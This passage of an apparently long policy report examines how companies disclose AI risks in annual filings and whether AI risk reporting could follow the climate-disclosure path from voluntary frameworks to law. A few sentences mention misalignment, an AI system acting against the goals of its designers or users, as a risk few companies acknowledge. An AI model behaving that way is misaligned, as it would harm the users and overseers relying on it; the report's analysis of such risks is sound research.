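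Jaworski and Sutton also looked for harm that AI had already caused, and found incidents in just four of the 9,821 reports. They think companies report most incidents elsewhere, if at all. They suggest that the reports are vague because boards may not yet have the information to be specific, or because companies may fear lawsuits and bad reactions from investors. Reports should improve as companies gain experience if the problem is a lack of information, but regulators may have to require more detail if companies are vague on purpose.

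American reports follow the same pattern. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 Form 10-K filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. They then read the AI passages of 50 companies closely and found mostly legal and competitive risks. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, job losses or environmental harm from AI. The largest technology companies often attributed harm to misuse by third parties and rarely to their own part in building the systems.

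The 8-K filings that Strauss and colleagues collected contain even less about risk. *Quality over Quantity* (Social Science Research Council, 2025) reports that they rarely mention safety, although the group had not yet analyzed the full text. Companies most often used a voluntary catch-all item, which suggests they did not know where AI events belonged. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together accounted for well under 1% of the filings.

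Investors have started to sue companies over misleading statements about AI, which is some sign that they respond to what companies say about it. The Social Science Research Council counted seven such US securities class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 by mid-September 2025. These cases punish exaggeration, but they may also encourage lawyers to keep risk warnings vague.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

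*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the AI risks that large companies acknowledge with those that experts consider most serious. The researchers selected the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected each company's latest annual report and any other official document that discussed AI risk or governance, 539 documents in all. A language model compared passages with a list of 24 risks, and a person reviewed the result for every company and risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

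Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Some of these companies may still have discussed AI, because the list leaves out ordinary commercial risks. A company that warned only about losing customers to rivals with better AI would probably count as acknowledging none of the 24.

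Saeri and colleagues took the experts' views from their own earlier survey, in which 272 specialists rated the same risks over three rounds. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Among the five experts judged most severe? | Acknowledged by the largest 100 | Estimate for the largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 35% | 16.1% |
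| Fraud and scams | No | 29% | 11.0% |
| False information | Yes | 16% | 8.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | No | 2% | 0.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralization | Yes | 0% | 0.0% |

"Competitive dynamics" here means developers or states racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, and "power centralization" means those who control advanced AI accumulating wealth and power. Severity and acknowledgement were not significantly correlated across the risks (Spearman's rho = −0.16), but the confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data could hide a moderate relationship in either direction. The high figure for weapons and cyberattacks is less reassuring because the category combines biological weapons with ordinary hacking, so a company worried only about hackers would count.

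Companies in the top 100 were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale. Even so, companies in sectors that experts called extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts held them most responsible for addressing.

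The sample included 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. The sample excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they were not listed companies. Saeri and colleagues also excluded model cards, where developers often publish tests for misaligned behavior, so 15% probably understates how many developers discuss the problem in public. Still, it is informative that so few discuss it in the documents that describe the company as a whole.

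### A standard list of risks

Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report against a standard list of risks instead of choosing their own. Every large company would cover a small common core, then add the risks its sector is vulnerable to and the risks it is responsible for because of its role in AI. A bank that uses a lending model would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks because it is large, on fraud because it is in finance, and on failures among interacting AI systems because it deploys AI. It would also state which risks each safeguard addresses. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 described some safeguard, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk.

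A standard list would stop companies from leaving out awkward subjects, much as the TCFD did in 2021 when it asked for Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions regardless of materiality. But a sentence acknowledging misalignment may tell readers nothing, unlike an emissions figure, which is informative even if the company would rather not provide it. The British reports show how easily companies can mention a risk without describing it. Linking risks to safeguards therefore seems more valuable than the list itself.

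Saeri and colleagues cite the 8% cut in British emissions as evidence of what disclosure can achieve. The British disclosure rule came before the TCFD's common framework, so it does not fit the sequence they describe, in which voluntary reports led to the framework and then to mandates that changed behavior. The rule also required companies to report a figure that still has no equivalent in AI reporting.

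### Harms that may never be material

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that companies may never discuss broader harms while they only have to disclose what is financially material, so better reporting habits would not fix everything.

Companies do acknowledge some harms to outsiders. They acknowledge discrimination, which hurts applicants and customers, more than any other risk, probably because they can be sued for it and embarrassed by it. The test works fairly well when the law or bad publicity makes the company bear the cost, but badly when nobody can trace the harm to one company. It may also fail for power centralization, because the company that gains the power might be an excellent investment.

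Catastrophes pose a different problem. American courts weigh an event's probability against its magnitude when they decide whether it is material, according to the Social Science Research Council, so an unlikely disaster can count in principle. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion whose systems have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is

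0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year.

The expected cost to the developer's shareholders, even if the disaster bankrupts it, is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

That is 0.1% of the company's value, which an investor could reasonably ignore. If the damage were ten times as large, the shareholders' expected loss would be the same.

### Can diversified investors fill the gap?

One reply is that large investors own shares across the whole market, so they bear losses throughout the economy. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, in a market worth $100 trillion. If the disaster destroyed $10 trillion, the fund would lose $100 billion, of which only $1 billion would come from its stake in the developer. If the disaster had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, removing the risk would be worth up to $100 million a year to the fund. Such an investor should want to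 know about the risk, and owns enough shares to ask the developer about it.

The climate evidence gives this argument some support. High-carbon companies with large institutional shareholders lost value when Britain announced compulsory emissions reporting, and investor engagement with particular companies was associated with less empty talk about climate. But the fund would pay the whole cost of pressing the developer and receive 1% of the benefit to shareholders, so it has a reason to leave the work to others. Its managers may not suffer much from a crash that hits every fund equally if clients compare them with the market index. The fund also profits from an AI boom, so it may not want the developer to slow down.

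Accounting standards are another obstacle. Under IFRS S1, damage to the rest of a shareholder's portfolio does not by itself make a risk material. Pressure from diversified investors has not visibly closed this gap in disclosure either. They hold shares in most of the world's 100 largest companies, and none of those companies acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics. Investors may not have asked yet, and the figures could change in a few years.

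Even a fund that asked about AI risk would care mainly about harm that lowers share prices. It would have little financial reason to ask about a few hundred unfair loan refusals, or about deaths that didn't affect share prices. A standard list or an impact test seems necessary to cover those harms.

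## From voluntary recommendations to law, and whether AI reporting could follow

Few companies will volunteer to report harms that cost their shareholders nothing, so a standard list of AI risks or an impact test would probably have to be required by law. The UK made climate reporting a legal requirement within six years of the TCFD's recommendations, and dozens of other countries have followed in some form. The United States and the EU, meanwhile, have been retreating from such requirements.

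### How climate reporting became law

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets, turned the TCFD's recommendations into a listing rule. From January 2021 companies with a premium listing had to comply or explain, and a year later the FCA extended the rule to most other listed companies. The government then put similar disclosures into company law with the Companies (Strategic Report) (Climate-related Financial Disclosure) Regulations 2022. These cover listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, and private companies with more than 500 employees and a turnover above £500 million. Every company covered must report, but its directors may leave out some items, including scenario analysis, if they explain why they reasonably believe readers don't need them to understand the business.

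The ISSB issued IFRS S2 in June 2023, and each country decides whether to adopt it. S&P Global (2026) counted 21 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's standards by 1 January 2026. By 22 July there were 35, including some where the standards are voluntary, and 11 more planned to adopt them, according to OneStop ESG's *ISSB Adoption Reaches 35 Jurisdictions as Brazil Retreats and South Korea Expands* (2026). The IFRS Foundation (2025) had counted 36 a year earlier because it included countries that were still finalizing their plans.

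These countries are moving at different speeds. South Korea recently lowered the asset threshold for its 2028 requirement from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion because of rising energy prices. New Zealand plans to align its climate rules with IFRS S2 but would not make the new version compulsory until 2033.

Britain published its version, the UK Sustainability Reporting Standards, in February 2026. The FCA had proposed in January to make the climate disclosures mandatory for listed companies, except for Scope 3 emissions (KPMG, 2026). The Investor Relations Society, whose members handle companies' dealings with shareholders, objected in *Aligning listed issuers' sustainability disclosures with international standards (CP26/5)* that this would move the UK faster and harder than most comparable countries. The final rules, in the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026), let companies either make each disclosure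 or explain why they haven't. They apply to financial years starting from January 2027, so the first reports will appear in 2028. Companies get an extra year for Scope 3 and two for subjects other than climate.

Companies do not have to get an outside firm to check the new reports, but they must disclose whether they did, according to BDO's *Sustainability reporting requirements and regulations for UK companies*. In the meantime, the 2022 regulations bind large companies. But a decade after the TCFD's recommendations, the listing rule will still let a company skip reporting if it explains why.

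### The American and European retreat

The SEC adopted a climate rule on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. It covered emissions, the management of climate risk and the effects of severe weather on companies' accounts. Opponents sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. After the change of administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court, and on 29 May 2026 it proposed to rescind the rule (SEC, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

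SEC Chair Atkins argued that disclosure rules should stay within the agency's legal authority, be guided by materiality, justify their costs and avoid dictating how companies behave (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure*, 2026). Public pension managers urged the SEC to keep its climate-disclosure rule, arguing that investors cannot always get the information elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). The SEC has apparently not taken a final vote on rescission, and the rule has never taken effect. Older rules still require companies to report material climate matters (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

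California tried to fill the gap with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023. SB 261 required companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a TCFD-style report on their climate-related financial risks every two years, with penalties of up to $50,000 a year. SB 253 required companies with revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions. SB 261 would cover about 2,675 companies and SB 253 about 1,971, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Business groups sued, arguing that the laws violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak.

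On 9 November 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let California require companies to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, but found that SB 261 and the Scope 3 requirement were probably unconstitutional. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges regarded a company's own emissions as factual information that matters to investors, and compared the disclosures to product warnings. They also accepted studies finding that compulsory reporting cut emissions by 7% to 8%, close to what Downar and colleagues found in Britain.

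SB 261 failed because it would require a company to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence its strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject. Scope 3 failed partly because companies would have to rely on other firms' data or on industry averages.

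The judges therefore allowed the requirement to report emissions figures but blocked the one for narrative reports on climate risk. If their reasoning stands, a state that required TCFD-style reports on AI would have a serious legal problem, because companies would again have to predict laws, lawsuits and public reactions on a contested subject. A duty to report how many hours a system was out of service, or how it scored on a specified test, would look more like the duty to report Scope 1 emissions. So the lack of a common unit for AI risk may be a legal weakness as well as a practical one.

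The ruling decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the case continues. The full court or the Supreme Court could disagree, and the trial judge must still decide whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 requirement. Courts have also traditionally given federal securities regulators more room to compel disclosure.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive was broader than the TCFD from the start. It applies both financial and impact materiality, and would originally have covered around 50,000 companies. In early 2026 the EU limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, mainly to reduce companies' paperwork, but kept the impact test for those still covered. Brazil, an early adopter of the ISSB's standards, replaced its mandatory rule with comply or explain in June, also citing cost.

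### What the TCFD's builders learned

Dan Firger, founder of the advisory firm Great Circle Capital Advisors, drew lessons for AI from this history in *From Carbon to Code*, a white paper published in March 2026 with the Omidyar Network. His firm interviewed dozens of people who built the TCFD, the SASB standards and two climate alliances of investors and banks. In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, Firger attributes climate reporting's success to sponsorship by financial regulators, a simple message that climate was a business issue, and about a decade of staged adoption.

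Firger blames the backlash partly on frameworks expanding beyond financial materiality into wider social and political questions, and partly on a confusing number of overlapping initiatives. He advises basing the case for AI reporting on financial materiality.

That explanation fits some of the evidence. Atkins's SEC objected that the climate rule went well beyond the concerns of securities law. But staying close to the TCFD did not protect SB 261, which required companies to report financial risks, while the emissions reporting requirement survived even though one of California's stated aims was to reduce emissions. In Brazil and the EU, the main complaint was cost. A narrower AI framework might face less opposition, but objections about paperwork or free speech could still defeat it. It would also leave out harms that are not financially material.

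Firger advises investors not to wait for an "AI TCFD" but to start questioning companies now, using good-enough definitions and measurements and improving them later. Climate finance needed decades of groundwork before a large framework could take hold, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. He also points out that AI has no equivalent of greenhouse gas emissions to organize around.

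Some investors already do. Abrams, of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, lists questions on topics such as workers' rights, energy use and the safeguards on AI systems, and the British pension manager Railpen has published its own framework. This seems a sensible start, and it may produce the definitions that a later standard needs. However, Firger's firm sells advice on responsible technology, and his partner, the Omidyar Network, has invested in Anthropic, so both have an interest in investors taking up the subject. Engagement also depends on shareholders being able to press a reluctant company, and the SEC moved this autumn to make that harder (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

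### Who would sponsor an AI version

The TCFD had the backing of the FSB and, through it, the G20. On AI, the FSB has so far concentrated on how banks' and insurers' own use of the technology could destabilize the financial system. It worries, for example, that many firms depend on the same few suppliers, or that similar models could make them all sell at once. This concern could lead to a disclosure project, much as Carney's concern about climate did. But the resulting framework might cover a bank's dependence on a model developer and leave out the model's effects on loan applicants.

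In a smaller step, the ISSB is considering changes to six SASB standards for technology and communications companies. A July staff paper gave several reasons, including the rapid spread of AI, new data rules and the industry's need for energy, water and minerals. Revising existing standards is quicker than writing a new one, and close to what Witzel and Bhargava asked for in 2023. The effect could be weak in Britain, though, because the UK's version of the ISSB standards says only that companies "may" consider the SASB standards, while the ISSB requires them to, as BDO notes.

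Firger proposes working through the SEC, whose examination priorities for 2026 treat AI as a core operational risk. Those priorities guide inspections of investment advisers, brokers and other firms the SEC supervises directly, but do not determine what an ordinary listed company must put in its annual report.

### The argument inside the SEC

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency, voted to recommend that the SEC issue guidance on AI disclosure. Under the recommendation, companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and disclose how their board oversees AI, if it does. They would also report how they use AI and, where material, its effects on their internal operations and on consumers.

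The committee wanted to fit these disclosures into existing parts of the annual report, such as the description of the business and management's discussion of results, and to give companies up to a year to prepare. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk, 40% provide disclosures about AI and 15% report on board oversight. The first two figures are hard to reconcile because companies must already disclose material risks. Either at least a fifth of the S&P 500 is failing to do so, or the two counts used different definitions.

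Atkins replied that existing rules already require companies to tell investors about anything material, including AI, and that the SEC should not write a checklist for every new development. Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why companies that use AI in different ways should report on it in the same way. She also thought a question about board oversight could push companies to set up an unnecessary committee. The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of directors and officers, quotes both. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (Ervine, 2025) reports that one committee member, John Gulliver, worried that the recommendations would add requirements just as the SEC was trying to cut them.

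Atkins is right that the law already covers material AI risks. But companies were already subject to these rules when they wrote the 10-K filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read, and those filings were still mostly about legal and competitive risks. The SEC could press for more detail without a new rule, since its staff can ask a company in writing to explain a vague passage.

Peirce's worry about committees has some support from climate reporting, where TCFD supporters expanded their governance disclosures more readily than their strategy disclosures. The committee's proposals also may not produce better information, since a company could define AI, name a board committee and still reveal very little. The D&O Diary criticizes the proposals for not expressly covering the risks of using AI or the effects of other companies' AI. It gives the example of Reddit, whose shareholders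 sued after Google's use of AI disrupted Reddit's business.

The recommendations do not bind the SEC, and Crowell & Moring expected the agency to ignore them. A future SEC might revive them, but companies that remember the climate rule may wait to see whether a court or the next administration overturns any resulting rule.

### How long the same path would take

Suppose the move from voluntary to mandatory AI reporting began in July 2026, when Partnership on AI published its draft, and took as long as it did for climate reporting in Britain.

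| Step | Climate date | Time since the TCFD's recommendations | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing rule takes effect | January 2021 | 3½ years | Early 2030 |
| First full year under company law ends | April 2023 | Nearly 6 years | Spring 2032 |
| International standard | June 2023 | 6 years | Summer 2032 |
| First listing-rule reports under the UK version of that standard | 2028 | About 11 years | 2037 |

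Firger expects the infrastructure that determines whether companies use AI responsibly to be built over the next four years. If so, only the listing rule would arrive in time, and it took the FCA three and a half years even with the backing of the FSB and the G20. AI reporting does not have that backing.

AI reporting could become law faster than climate reporting did, however. The SEC proposed its cybersecurity rule in March 2022, adopted it in July 2023, and was receiving reports of serious attacks by that December. It moved quickly because it was willing to act and was adding to forms that companies already filed. An AI rule like the one Strauss and colleagues proposed could use the same forms, so a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of time.

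### Which developers securities law reaches

Several of the main AI developers, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, are already listed in the United States. As with a large bank, their size limits what they must report. A $500 million loss from an AI failure would be less than 1% of Alphabet's annual profit, but it could be material for a smaller company that only develops AI.

Even a few stock market listings by such companies would therefore add a lot of information. A company that goes public must describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The threat of lawsuits gives a developer good reason to mention misalignment or misuse in its prospectus, but it also encourages the developer to list everything that might go wrong without indicating how likely any of it is.

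American investor rules would still not cover a private foreign developer such as China's DeepSeek, but safety rules can cover any company that offers its models in a given jurisdiction, whoever owns the company.

### The route through safety rules

Governments have begun to require AI reports for reasons that have little to do with investors. The mildest version is voluntary. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process, and in February 2025 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for it. Developers answer a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. About 20 organizations took part in the first round. This framework is the closest parallel to the TCFD's early years, with a common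 format, public answers and no penalty for vague ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some AI risk reporting compulsory. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new model.

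Some of the most useful information under SB 53 goes to the state instead of the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an independent audit, only that developers say how far they used outside evaluators, so the state depends heavily on the companies' own accounts.

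SB 53 may also be vulnerable to the argument that defeated SB 261, since a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is partly a prediction about a contested subject. Its requirement to report incidents looks safer because it covers events that have already happened.

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more power to check what developers report. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Those that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the office a detailed safety report on each such model. The public sees at most a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Readers of TCFD reports have no comparable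 powers, and a company has less reason to be vague when it is writing for an expert who can test its claims.

Under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An audit could provide the independent check that SB 53 and the Hiroshima framework lack. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. It is also not yet clear who besides the companies will read the findings.

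Most of these rules apply to developers, so they would not cover a bank that buys a lending model. The EU's AI Act is the exception, because it classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. The EU has postponed the Act's provisions on high-risk uses to December 2027. Once they apply, a bank that scores borrowers in the EU will have to assess how the model could affect applicants' rights and send the results to a national regulator.
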